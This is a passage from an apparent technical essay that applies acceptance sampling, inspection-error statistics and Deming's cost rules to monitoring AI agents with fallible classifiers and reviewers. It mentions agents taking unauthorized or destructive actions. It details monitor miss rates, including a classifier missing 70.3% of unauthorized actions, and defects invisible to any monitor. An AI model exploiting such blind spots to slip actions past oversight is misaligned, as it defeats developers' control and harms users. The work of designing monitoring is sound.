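A monitor that makes mistakes flags each sampled output with probability *p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*, the apparent defect rate. Collins, Case and Bennett therefore use this rate in place of *p* in the acceptance formula. Khan and Duffuaa repeat Collins, Case and Bennett's example with four combinations of error rates. In the example, the inspector checks 150 items from a batch of 4,000 and accepts the batch if it flags no more than five. The table gives the results for batches that are 5% defective. If a batch is rejected, the monitor checks the rest of it, and the developer discards everything the monitor flags.

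| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Apparent rate | Batches accepted | Outputs checked per batch | Defects released per batch | Outgoing defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 3,100 | 45 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 15% | 4.25% | 38% | 2,530 | 93 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0 | 5.95% | 11% | 3,570 | 22 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 5.2% | 20% | 3,220 | 63 | 1.6% |

With misses alone, the plan accepts 38% of these batches instead of 23%. Adding a 1% false-alarm rate brings the apparent defect rate back to 5.2%, so a monitor with both faults accepts almost as many batches as a perfect one, and checking only the acceptance rate would reveal little wrong. Yet this monitor releases 63 defects per batch instead of 45. When it checks a rejected batch in full, it leaves about 30 of the 200 defects, while a perfect inspector would leave none.

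The two errors cancel when *p* = *α*/(*α* + *β*), here 6.25%. False alarms outnumber misses in batches with a lower defect rate, and the reverse is true in batches with a higher one. A batch with 1% defects would pass a perfect inspector 99.6% of the time but this monitor only 94% of the time, while at 8% defects the monitor accepts batches slightly more often than a perfect inspector would. Errors flatten the curve because the difference between two batches' apparent defect rates is only 1 − *α* − *β* times the difference between their true rates, or 0.84 times here, which makes good and bad batches harder to tell apart.

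False alarms also have a benefit. Khan and Duffuaa explain that they lower the outgoing defect rate by causing more batches to get a full inspection. Misses raise the outgoing rate and reduce the amount of inspection. Khan and Duffuaa found the same pattern for double sampling, in which an inconclusive first sample leads to a second. In the table, a 1% false-alarm rate halves the number of released defects and adds about 470 checks per batch. The benefit depends on somebody inspecting the rejected batches.

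Misses also remove a guarantee that made these plans attractive to factories. With a perfect inspector, the outgoing rate in this example averages at most about 2%, however bad the incoming batches are, because the plan rejects the worst batches and full inspection then removes their defects. Dodge and Romig dated this limit to 1927. With a 15% miss rate, there is no such limit. Once the plan rejects nearly every batch, a fallible monitor is inspecting nearly every output, and the outgoing rate rises with the base rate as in the previous section. It reaches 3.6% when a fifth of the outputs are defective and 13% when half are.

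### Tolerating no flags

If the defects are harmful actions, a developer may not want to accept a batch in which the monitor has flagged anything. The plan then has *c* = 0. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs are defective, the sample must be large enough that a batch with exactly 1% defects would pass at most 5% of the time. For a perfect inspector this means

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

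and the smallest *n* that satisfies it is 299. If the monitor misses 17% of defects, as Anthropic's classifier did, each check has only a 0.83% chance of finding a defect in such a batch, and the plan needs 360 clean checks. Even a monitor that missed half of all defects would need only 598. Random misses are therefore fairly cheap to make up for, because the required sample grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *β*).

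False alarms are a much bigger problem for this plan. At the classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a defect-free batch would pass 360 checks without a flag only about 24% of the time (0.996³⁶⁰). At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would pass even the 299-check plan only 5% of the time, because it would get as many flags as a batch with 1% defects would get from a perfect inspector.

Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, also found that the chance of acceptance fell steeply when the rate of each kind of error was only 1%. The paper found that the usual shortcut, which puts the apparent rate into the formula above, overstates both the chance of acceptance and the required sample size compared with an exact calculation for finite batches. Developers who use the shortcut will therefore check somewhat more outputs than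 they need to.

One remedy is to tolerate some flags and take a larger sample. Khan and Duffuaa recommend designing plans around the inspector's average errors. For the monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, such a plan would need about 1,300 checks, more than four times as many as a perfect inspector needs. If it allows up to nine flags, it would accept 96% of defect-free batches and fewer than 5% of batches with 1% defects.

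Having a strong reviewer examine the flags would usually be simpler. In a defect-free batch, 360 checks produce between one and two false alarms on average, so the reviewer has very little to read. If the reviewer is reliable, the developer can accept the batch unless the reviewer confirms a defect, and the 360-check plan works again. The reviewer doesn't see defects that the monitor missed, but the larger sample already allows for those.

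### Several inspectors on the same sample

Several monitors could also check each sampled output. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, derived the operating characteristic curves for such plans. They point out that one cannot combine the inspectors' separate chances of accepting the batch as if they were independent, because all the inspectors see the same sample. If it happens to contain no defects, all of them are likely to accept.

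In their example, a fashion house receives batches of 15 garments. Five invented inspectors each examine the same three garments and tolerate one defective garment. They range from an expert to a nervous beginner who overlooks defects and also reports false ones. In the middle scenario of three, their false-alarm rates run from 6% to 30% and their miss rates from 5.5% to 44.5%.

Maisano and colleagues compared a *majority* rule, under which a garment passes if most of the inspectors pass it, with a *unanimity* rule, under which all of them must. Unanimity is the either-blocks rule from the previous section, extended to five checkers. The majority rule's curve stayed close to the ideal one in the low-error and middle scenarios. The unanimity rule's curve was reasonable only when errors were low. Otherwise, the rule rejected most batches, including very good ones. It mattered much less whether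 the inspectors combined their verdicts garment by garment or each judged the whole batch first.

Their error rates show why the rules differ so much. In the middle scenario, a majority wrongly flags about 4% of good garments and misses about 7% of defective ones. That is roughly as good as the best inspector in the group, without anyone having to know in advance who the best inspector is. Under unanimity, the group misses almost no defective garments, but at least one of the five inspectors objects to about 66% of good ones. If the inspectors vote on each garment first, a defect-free batch passes 99.5% of the time under majority and 26% under unanimity.

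In the scenario with the highest error rates, where two of the inspectors missed more than 80% of defects, even the majority-voting curve moved away from the ideal and rose in places as batches got worse. A plan that checks three garments and allows one to be defective is very lenient, so it is not a hard test of either rule.

The zero-flag plan, which accepts a batch only if no sampled output is flagged, is a harder test. Suppose that five independent monitors, each with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, check every sampled output. If all five must clear each output, a defect-free batch would pass 299 checks only about once in 400 tries. If a majority decides, 310 checks would be enough to rule out a 1% defect rate, and a defect-free batch would almost always pass. But five monitors making 310 checks each produce 1,550 verdicts, more than the 1,300 that a single monitor needs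 if the developer tolerates nine flags. For a decision about the whole batch, a better-designed plan can therefore do about as well as adding four monitors.

All of these figures assume independent errors, as Maisano and colleagues acknowledge, and five copies of one model would probably share many of theirs.

### What a larger sample cannot reveal

The figure of 360 checks is correct only if the monitor misses 17% of the defects in the batch being inspected. The required sample size depends on the average miss rate, regardless of whether the misses come from random lapses or from a mixture of easy and impossible cases. But a batch may contain a different mixture from the one on which the developer measured the 17%. In the outside test of Claude Code described earlier, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it checked. At that miss rate, the same conclusion would require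 1,008 clean checks, and 360 would show only that the defect rate was below about 2.8%.

If all the defects in a batch are of the invisible kind described in the previous section, no number of checks by the monitor will reveal them. A batch in which 5% of the patches contain such a defect would pass 10,000 checks as easily as a batch with none. More sampling makes the developer more certain of what the monitor would find if it checked every patch, which in this case is nothing.

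### Recovering the true rate

To estimate the defect rate itself, a developer solves the equation for the apparent rate:

*p* = (apparent rate − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who proposed it in 1978 for surveys that use imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. In its example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Without the correction, its verdicts make any model with a true accuracy below 75% look better than it is, and any model above 75% look worse. The uncorrected verdicts therefore understate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

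The correction works well when both error rates are known precisely and defects are fairly common. It fails when the base rate is smaller than the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. In the first section's example, a mistake of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate changed the estimated defect rate from 1% to 2.3%. The estimate can even be negative. If 0.1% of outputs are defective, a monitor with the usual 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-alarm rate will flag about 0.48% of all outputs. A developer who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.5% will then calculate a defect rate below zero.

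This problem arose early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, were positive. The researchers knew the test's false-alarm rate only from 401 samples without antibodies, two of which had tested positive. After adjusting for the makeup of the population, they estimated an infection rate of 2.75%, with a 95% interval from 2.01% to 3.49%. Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, reanalysed the data with a method that accounted more fully for uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. This gave an interval from 0.09% to 3.51%, or from 0.27% to 3.63% if one assumed beforehand that the false-alarm rate was probably low. The lower limit is close to zero because, if the true false-alarm rate had been 1.5%, false alarms alone could have produced all fifty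 positives, and there would still have been a 6% chance of two or fewer false alarms among the 401 known negatives.

Testing more residents would not have solved this. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the terms used here is

Var(*p*) ≈ [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*α*(1 − *α*)/*g* + *p*²*β*(1 − *β*)/*d*] / (1 − *α* − *β*)²

where *a* is the apparent rate, *n* the number of outputs in the sample, *g* the number of known good outputs used to measure the false-alarm rate, and *d* the number of known defects used to measure the miss rate. A larger sample shrinks only the first term, and the other two stay the same however many outputs the monitor checks.

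Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example in which the second term dominates. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had measured the test's false-alarm rate on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from those 32 people. Even with unlimited survey participants, the standard error would still have been about 3.3 points.

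The variance formula also shows which labelled examples are most useful to collect. When defects are rare, *p*² is tiny, so uncertainty about the miss rate hardly affects the estimate, and uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for almost all of the error. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring both rates roughly on a small pilot set, then dividing the remaining labels between good and bad examples to make the interval as short as possible. For the monitor above, at a base rate of 0.1%, the best split is nearly 170 known good outputs for each known defect. Even with that split, estimating the base rate to within half its value would take about 90,000 known good outputs. A developer who uses the same monitor to screen individual outputs needs known defects instead, because the miss rate can only be measured on them.

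The correction also becomes less reliable as its denominator, 1 − *α* − *β*, approaches zero, because the monitor's verdicts carry less information and any error in the other quantities is magnified. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can spoil a comparison between two models. Lee and colleagues had shown that a developer can reuse error rates measured on one set of answers for another set, which would save a lot of labelling, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For one judge, Mistral Large, 1 − *α* − *β* was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, so the judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes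 an error of about eleven points in the corrected one. Sharing error rates between the two models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the better one.

Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which does not use separate error rates at all. People label some of the outputs of the model under study, and the estimate starts from the defect rate among those. The monitor's verdicts on the remaining outputs only adjust it:

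estimate = defect rate in the labelled set + *λ* × (apparent rate in all outputs − apparent rate in the labelled set)

The weight *λ* is larger when the monitor's verdicts are more informative, so a poor monitor does little harm. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind become biased if the labelled outputs differ in makeup from the rest. This objection is serious when the developer reuses an old labelled set, but much less serious when the developer draws the labelled outputs at random from the same batch. The method still needs many labels when defects are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will contain one defect on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

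## Theory: when it costs least to check everything, a sample or nothing

The acceptance plans in the previous section start from a defect rate that the developer will tolerate, but don't establish whether reaching that rate is worth the expense. Deming, in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, thought this was the wrong place to start. He wrote that a company that accepts up to 3% defective parts is telling its supplier that it wants three bad parts in every hundred. He wanted factories to work out how much inspection would minimize the combined cost of checks and defects.

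### Deming's rule

Deming considered a factory that buys one kind of part. Checking a part costs *k*₁. If a defective part slips through, the finished product fails its final test, and someone has to take it apart, repair it and test it again, at a cost of *k*₂. Whenever the factory finds a bad part, early or late, it also pays *k* for a good replacement. With a share *p* of defective parts, the average cost per part is

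checking every part: *k*₁ + *pk*

checking none: *p*(*k*₂ + *k*)

The replacement cost *pk* appears in both, so it doesn't affect the choice. Checking every part is cheaper than checking none if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and more expensive if *p* is smaller.

One television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each, and found that one or two in 10,000 were defective, or about 0.015%. Replacing a defective circuit after assembly cost about $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. Testing therefore wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, and at 60 circuits per set this came to almost a tenth of the cost of making the television.

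The same calculation favoured checking at a New York bank. Verifying a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500 on average, so checking saved money if more than one transaction in 2,000 had an error. The bank's staff made errors in at least one in 1,000. But Deming notes that a verifier may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best, and his rule does not account for this. If the error rate is one in 1,000 and the verifier finds half of the errors, each check prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × $500, or 25 cents, so checking only breaks even.

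### Extending the rule to a fallible monitor

Let *K* be the cost of one check, *E* the cost of an escaped defect and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Let *H* be the cost of dealing with a correctly flagged output, such as having the agent find another way to do the task. An unchecked output costs *pE* on average. A checked one costs *K* + *pβE* + *p*(1 − *β*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*αF*. Checking is cheaper when

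*p*(1 − *β*)*E* > *K* + (1 − *p*)*αF* + *p*(1 − *β*)*H*

The left side is the harm the monitor prevents, and the right side is the cost of running it and responding to its flags. Deming's factory had a final test that caught every bad part before the product left the building. When a model deletes a branch or gives a wrong answer, there is usually no later test to catch the error before it affects the user, so *E* has to include the damage to the user.

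Suppose a check costs $0.002, a missed defect costs $50, a false alarm costs $0.05, and handling a true flag costs nothing extra. For the monitor with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, checking saves money when more than about one action in 19,000 is defective. At a base rate of 1%, each check prevents about 41 cents of harm on average and costs about a fifth of a cent, including false alarms.

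False alarms can easily cost more than the checks. At $5 each, false alarms would add two cents per action, ten times the price of a check, and would raise the break-even rate to about one defect in 1,900 actions.

The escape cost is the hardest number to obtain. Deming (1975) insisted in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost as a result. Baudin (2017) makes the same complaint in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* about an otherwise "logically unimpeachable" rule. For a cheap monitor, a rough guess is often enough. At a base rate of 1%, the example monitor is worth running if an escape costs more than about 26 cents, and few developers would put the figure lower. The guess matters much more for an expensive check. If a strong reviewer costs $5 per action and misses 10% of defects,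 reviewing every action at the same base rate is worthwhile only if an escape costs more than about $556.

### Where a strong reviewer pays

With the escape cost back at $50, the $5 reviewer is worth paying for only where more than about 11% of outputs are defective, so reviewing every action in a stream where 1% are defective would lose money. A cascade, which sends the reviewer only the actions that the cheap monitor flags, makes economic sense because defects are much more common among those actions. About 68% of them are defective, so reviewing one prevents about $30 of harm. Only about 0.17% of the actions the monitor passes are defective, so reviewing one of those prevents less than eight cents of harm.

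The $30 figure applies when a flagged action would go ahead without review. If the system can block flagged actions itself, the reviewer helps only by releasing good ones, and will sometimes release bad ones too. The table gives average costs for 10,000 actions with 100 defects, assuming that the reviewer raises no false alarms and misses 10% of the defects it examines.

| Policy | Defects released | Total cost if a false alarm costs $0.05 | Total cost if a false alarm costs $100 |
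|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Monitor checks everything and blocks what it flags | 17 | $872 | $4,830 |
| Monitor checks everything, reviewer decides on the flags | 25 | $1,898 | $1,898 |
| Reviewer checks everything | 10 | $50,500 | $50,500 |

When a false alarm costs five cents, because the agent just tries something else, the reviewer is a waste of money. The developer pays $613 for reviews that save $2 in false alarms and let through eight defects that the monitor had caught. When a false alarm costs $100, for example because it throws away hours of work, the cascade costs less than half as much as the monitor alone. The developer could also reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to flag fewer outputs, but under the bell-curve model used earlier, even the best threshold would leave the cost at about $2,400.

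Deming described a cascade for factories that have an expensive master test and a cheap one. The factory sets the cheap test so strictly that it never passes a part the master test would reject, then gives the master test only to parts that fail the cheap one. If the master test costs $1.20, the cheap one costs ten cents and 40% of parts need both, the factory saves 62 cents per part, about half. It misses no more bad parts than it would with the master test alone, which could not be guaranteed with most monitors.

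Deming suggested checking whether a cheap test saves money overall by putting 200 items through that test and a more expensive one, then adding up the cost of the disagreements. This trial is sensible when defects are common, but at a base rate of 1%, 200 outputs contain about two defects, too few to measure how often the cheap test misses them.

### When to block an output

The right response to an output depends on the probability that it is defective, *q*. Releasing it costs *qE* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *q*)*F*. The two are equal at

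*q* = *F*/(*E* + *F*)

and the developer should block anything at or above that probability. Writers on the subject often put this as *C*_FR/(*C*_FA + *C*_FR), where *C*_FR is the cost of rejecting a good item and *C*_FA the cost of accepting a bad one. (A later section describes a test of this rule in code review.) With a $50 escape and a $100 false alarm, the threshold is 67%. With a five-cent false alarm it is 0.1%.

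A review is worth most when *q* is close to the threshold, because the cheaper of the two automatic choices costs the most there. Even then, a perfect reviewer could save at most *EF*/(*E* + *F*) per output. That is about $33 when a false alarm costs $100 and just under five cents when it costs five cents, so in the second case a $5 review is never worth paying for.

Of the actions that the example monitor passes, 0.17% are defective, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so the rule would block them too. This means the monitor is too lenient for these prices. If it flagged 5% of good actions, it would release only two or three defects, and the total cost would fall from $872 to about $170. Five cents is also a believable price only for an occasional mistaken block. If every action is blocked, the agent does no work, and its users lose far more than five cents an action.

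### All or none

In 1994, Vander Wiel and Vardeman proved a general version of Deming's conclusion. If items are independent and identically distributed, and the total cost is the sum of costs that arise in the same way for each item, the best policy is to inspect either every item or none. This holds for a wide class of inspection plans, even if inspectors make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent.

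The example shows why checking only some actions is never the cheapest option under these conditions. An unchecked action costs 50 cents on average and a checked one about nine cents. Checking a random half costs about 29 cents per action, halfway between the two. Each additional check saves the same amount, about 41 cents, so checking every action costs least.

A sample can't show which batches are bad if every output has the same known chance of being defective, independently of the others. If that chance is 1%, a sample with five defects in 100 is just an unlucky draw, and about 1% of the rest of the batch should still be defective. Deming noted that under these conditions testing samples reveals no more about the batches than tossing coins would.

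Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, point out that when the defect rate is constant, the batches a sampling plan rejects are no worse than those it accepts. In their example, the defect rate is always 4% and a defective item costs $30 to replace later, so checking nothing would cost $1.20 per item. A standard military sampling plan would cost $1.36 and full inspection $1.60.

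### When a sample pays

Sampling is useful when the defect rate varies and nobody knows its current value. Suppose a strong model's patches arrive in batches of 1,000. Nine batches in ten are 0.1% defective, but one in ten is 20% defective, perhaps because an update went wrong. The average defect rate is about 2.1%, well below the $5 reviewer's break-even rate of 11%. Checking nothing costs $1,045 per batch on average, and checking everything costs about $5,100.

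Now suppose the reviewer examines 20 patches from each batch, and the other 980 only if at least one of the 20 is flagged. This catches 98% of the bad batches and lowers the average cost to about $820. If the reviewer knew each batch's true defect rate in advance, the average cost would be $645, so sampling 20 patches achieves more than half of the possible saving. The sample is informative here because a flag makes it much more likely that the batch is bad.

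Deming called it a "state of chaos" when the defect rate swings widely and unpredictably around the break-even point. For this case he recommended rules by Joyce Orsini, who had studied the problem in her 1982 doctoral dissertation:

- If an escape costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, check everything.
- If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, check 200 items from each batch, and check the rest only if one of them is defective.
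- If it costs less than 10 times as much, check nothing.

In the running example, an escape costs 25,000 times as much as a check by the cheap monitor, so the monitor should check everything. An escape costs only ten times as much as a strong review, so the strong reviewer is on the border between checking a sample and checking nothing.

Francis Anscombe proposed a more flexible plan. After a first sample, the inspector checks further groups of *k*₂/*k*₁ items and stops once the number of defects found is one less than the number of samples. At the break-even defect rate, a group of that size contains one defect on average, so the inspector continues for about as long as the defects found justify the cost of inspection. Deming thought this plan came close to the lowest possible cost in any circumstances but was harder to apply than Orsini's rules.

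Clustered defects also make checks informative. If a machine breaks down partway through a batch and spoils everything afterwards, finding a bad item means all the later ones are bad, and finding a good item means all the earlier ones are good. *Economic optimization of off-line inspection* (2000) works out which items to inspect, and in what order, for machines that break down at random. Wang and Hung study a deteriorating process and calculate what to do without any inspection. The factory accepts items up to a break-even point, where wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting carry the same penalty, and rejects the rest.

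The same reasoning could apply to an agent's session. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of introducing a misunderstanding that ruins that action and every later one. If letting a bad action through costs $50 and a false alarm costs $100, a developer without a monitor should accept the first 109 actions and reject the rest. A single check partway through would allow a much better decision, because the result is evidence about all the other actions. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so one bad action is weaker evidence about later ones than it would be for a broken machine.

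Reviewers may not have time to check every flag. Suppose the example monitor screens 10,000 actions a day and raises about 123 flags, but reviewers can check only 50. If a false alarm costs $100, they should check the outputs closest to the 67% threshold, while the system blocks the more suspicious ones and releases the less suspicious ones. This is partial checking, but the outputs are not chosen at random. Deming warned that plans which inspect the rest of a batch after a bad sample make the workload unpredictable, and that a production manager who is short of parts may take them uninspected.

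The total loss may not be the sum of the losses from each item. Suppose a customer imposes a large penalty if more than 50 of 10,000 actions are defects that escape, and nothing otherwise. With 100 defects and the example monitor, checking about 60% of the actions brings the average number of escapes down to 50, and checking somewhat more protects against bad luck. Further checks beyond that have no value to the developer. False alarms may have a similar threshold if users tolerate one mistaken block a day but turn the monitor off after ten. If the first escape does all the damage, as when a secret leaks, stopping half of many leaks achieves very little, and the best choice is again to check everything or nothing.

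### The argument against Deming's rule

The critics' best argument against Deming's rule is that it helps only people who already know which side of the break-even point they are on. Brown and Rutemiller say the purpose of sampling is to guard against sudden increases in the defect rate. A factory that has stopped checking because its supplier was good last year may not discover such an increase until its customers report it.

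In 1985, Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice agreed with Deming's rule, and that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. But he identified a critical assumption, that control charts (plots of measurements over time that show when a process has changed) monitor production continuously and that no batch from a period of trouble reaches the inspector. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop full inspection. In several of Papadakis's cases, factories had not reached that point over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

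Deming conceded much of this. He wrote that people who don't know their defect rate should not adopt a policy of checking nothing, and that a factory with such a policy should still examine some incoming material. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) likewise advises inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under statistical control. Deming therefore keeps sampling, but uses it to learn whether *p* has changed rather than to decide what to do with a batch.

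The critics' argument seems stronger for AI than it was for factories. A model update, a new group of users or an attacker can change the defect rate within a day, and developers rarely have years of stable records. Low rates are also expensive to establish. Deming calculates that at one defect in 5,000, an inspector has to check 80,000 parts to find 16 bad ones, and the estimate still has a standard error of 25%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's defect rate is below the example monitor's break-even rate of one in 19,000, even a perfect reviewer would have to check about 57,000 actions and find no defects. At $5 each, those checks would cost $285,000, while running the cheap monitor on the same actions would cost $114. Running such a monitor on everything is almost always cheaper than proving it unnecessary, so the question of whether to sample applies mainly to the expensive reviewer.

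Baudin shows that a defect-free sample adds little confidence in a batch from an excellent producer. If a supplier has delivered a million parts with three defects, a new batch of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of containing none. Checking 260 of the parts without finding a defect raises this to only 99.7%, and checking 760 raises it to 99.9%. He thinks sampling is more useful for detecting change, because a single defect from such a supplier is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. This holds only if the test never raises false alarms, as Baudin assumes.

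### Checking until the stream looks clean

Dodge proposed a plan in 1943 that suits production without natural batches. The inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are clean, and then checks only a random fraction *f*. As soon as one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item. Finished items don't have to be held until a batch is judged, so the plan fits an agent's commands better than batch plans do.

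It also reacts fairly quickly to a sudden rise in defects. Suppose the strong reviewer has moved to checking one output in ten, and the defect rate jumps from almost zero to 20%. Each output then has a 1.8% chance of triggering full checking (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9), so it starts after about 56 outputs on average. About 11 of those are defective, and all but one get through. That may be acceptable for wrong answers in a draft, but not for commands that delete data.

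False alarms interfere with this plan because each one restarts the count. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and *i* = 100, a perfect stream passes 100 checks in a row only about 67% of the time (0.996¹⁰⁰). With *f* = 10%, the monitor still checks only about 14% of that stream. But a cautious developer might require 1,000 clean checks in a row. A perfect stream would achieve this less than 2% of the time, and the monitor would check about 86% of the outputs even though none was defective. As with the zero-flag plans, the simplest solution is to have a strong reviewer confirm each flag before the count restarts.

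Misses cause the opposite problem by letting a bad stream return to sampling too soon. At a base rate of 1%, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 10%, the example monitor checks about 28% of the outputs and catches about 23% of the defects. Its checks cost a fifth of a cent each, so there would be no reason to settle for that. Dodge's plan makes more sense for a reviewer whose time is expensive.

### Placing fallible checks along a line

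Many products go through several tests in sequence, and the earlier tests affect what reaches the later ones. Deming observed that the cost of correcting a defect often rises about tenfold with each stage of production, which favours early checks, but these may be unable to detect subtler defects. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* models where to place inspection stations to minimise the cost per good unit that the customer accepts, when inspectors make errors either at known, constant rates or erratically.

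In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein (1997) tried to apply such a model at a Hewlett-Packard factory. Every circuit board went through three stages of testing. The first measured each component separately, the second simulated the board's working conditions, and the third tested the finished product. Later stages could reveal subtler faults, but made it harder to trace a fault to its source. Inspection accounted for about half of the manufacturing cost, and managers vaguely suspected that they were testing too much.

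Chevalier and Wein derived a cutoff for each measurement. The factory should reject a component when the probability that it is bad reaches the cost of a repair at this stage divided by the cost of letting one more defect into the next stage. This ratio differs slightly from *F*/(*E* + *F*) because rejecting a component costs the same whether it is good or bad. Technicians have to investigate every possible cause before they can call a rejection mistaken. The two formulas give almost the same threshold when a repair costs much less than a missed defect.

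The model's recommended plan dropped at least one stage for each of three representative board types. Skipping the second stage would cut inspection costs by an estimated 20% for one type, keeping only the second would cut them by 23% for another, and skipping the first would cut them by 6.5% for the third. For all four of the inductors examined, measurement error varied more than the components themselves did, so the test could not separate good ones from bad. About 55% of the components that failed the first stage were good.

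Yet Chevalier and Wein could not calculate the best policy, even with nearly 24,000 measurements from a controlled experiment, because the quality of the boards reaching each stage depended on the earlier tests and the factory had records from only one arrangement. The cutoffs were also extremely sensitive to estimation errors. In one calculation, a cutoff meant to fall where components had a 90% chance of being good fell where they had only a 20% to 40% chance, because the spread of the measurement error was overestimated by 11%. Chevalier and Wein instead used a simpler rule that placed each cutoff where a component was equally likely to be good or bad. The factory used this rule for some key tests and omitted the first stage for a number of boards. Its engineers believed that this saved a significant amount of money but could not say how much. After about two years, new products had made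 the model obsolete.

A developer who adds, removes or retunes a monitor in a cascade faces the same difficulty, because doing so changes the mix of outputs that reaches the strong reviewer. Running both arrangements for a while on randomly chosen traffic would provide the comparison missing from the Hewlett-Packard records.

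## Experiments with human inspectors, and with a human and a classifier on the same items

The calculations so far assumed values for the inspector's error rates, but researchers have been measuring these rates in people since at least 1952, when H. J. Jacobson published *A Study of Inspector Accuracy*. In 2026, Anthropic reported how people and a classifier judged the same dangerous commands, which makes it possible to calculate how much a second inspector adds.

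### How many defects people find

Quality engineers often say that people who inspect every item catch about 80% of defects, but this figure doesn't seem to come from any single experiment. Its most likely origin is a statement that See and colleagues credit to a 1975 work by Drury and Fox, that most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%. If nearly all of those errors are misses, inspectors detect 70% to 80% of defects, and 80% is the top of that range. The trade publication I-Connect007 instead gives 87% and credits Juran's *Quality Handbook*. Lee and Hong (2011), in *A Sampling Inspection Plan with Human Error*, cite Jacobson for error rates above 45% even among experienced inspectors, but don't say what those people were inspecting or which kind of error they made.

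A single detection rate for human inspectors would be misleading, because detection depends so much on the task. See and colleagues give an error rate of one in 1,000 for the very simplest accept-or-reject decisions, but a detection rate of only about 50% for one method of finding surface cracks in metal and other materials. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarizes See's review of research since the 1950s for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In that research, misses were more common than false alarms, no defect was found by every inspector, and detection was not stable over time. See then trained working inspectors to 90% accuracy and had them examine 100 foil tabs of a kind used in safety-critical components. In the early results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the type of defect.

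I-Connect007 also states that inspecting everything three times raises effectiveness from 87% to 99.7%. The formula for independent checks gives almost the same result (1 − 0.13³ = 99.8%), so the figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, describes a real case in which inspectors of ball bearings found 63% of the defects on a first pass and a further 16% on a second. Two independent passes of equal quality would have missed 14% of the defects, but these missed 21%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the misses. In another case, ten people independently inspected an electronic module, and the detection of critical defects stopped improving after the sixth inspector.

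### Searching, then deciding

Inspectors have to find a suspicious feature before they can judge it, and they can fail at either step. During a search the eyes jump from point to point, and a small defect far from all of those points goes unnoticed. Lee and Hong timed 15 students as they looked for a letter A among other symbols on a screen, 30 times each. The chance of having found it after *t* seconds roughly followed

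P(found) = 1 − e^(−*t*/29.74)

which comes to 15% after five seconds, 64% after 30 and 87% after a minute. An inspector with 30 seconds per item would therefore miss more than a third of such defects without misjudging anything. Extra time has a cost besides wages, because it gives the inspector more opportunity to see a fault in a good item. Embrey reports that studies of coins, glass bottles and food products found both effects.

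An inspector's decision depends partly on things unrelated to the item. Embrey mentions a group of fabric inspectors, some of whom rejected 53% of the product and others 13%, because some of them didn't know that the specification allowed a tolerance of three millimetres. In a hosiery factory, inspectors could mark a faulty item as a reject or as mendable, and the menders earned much more from the mendable ones. The inspectors marked almost everything as mendable because the menders pressured them and the standards were unclear. A programmer who wants a task finished has a similar reason to approve whatever the agent asks for.

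### Rare defects

In 1968, Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task with four different defect rates. Inspectors detected a smaller share of the defects when defects were rarer, and Harris concluded that rarity makes inspection less accurate. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the data in 1975 and found no significant differences in *d′*, a measure of the ability to tell defects from good items.

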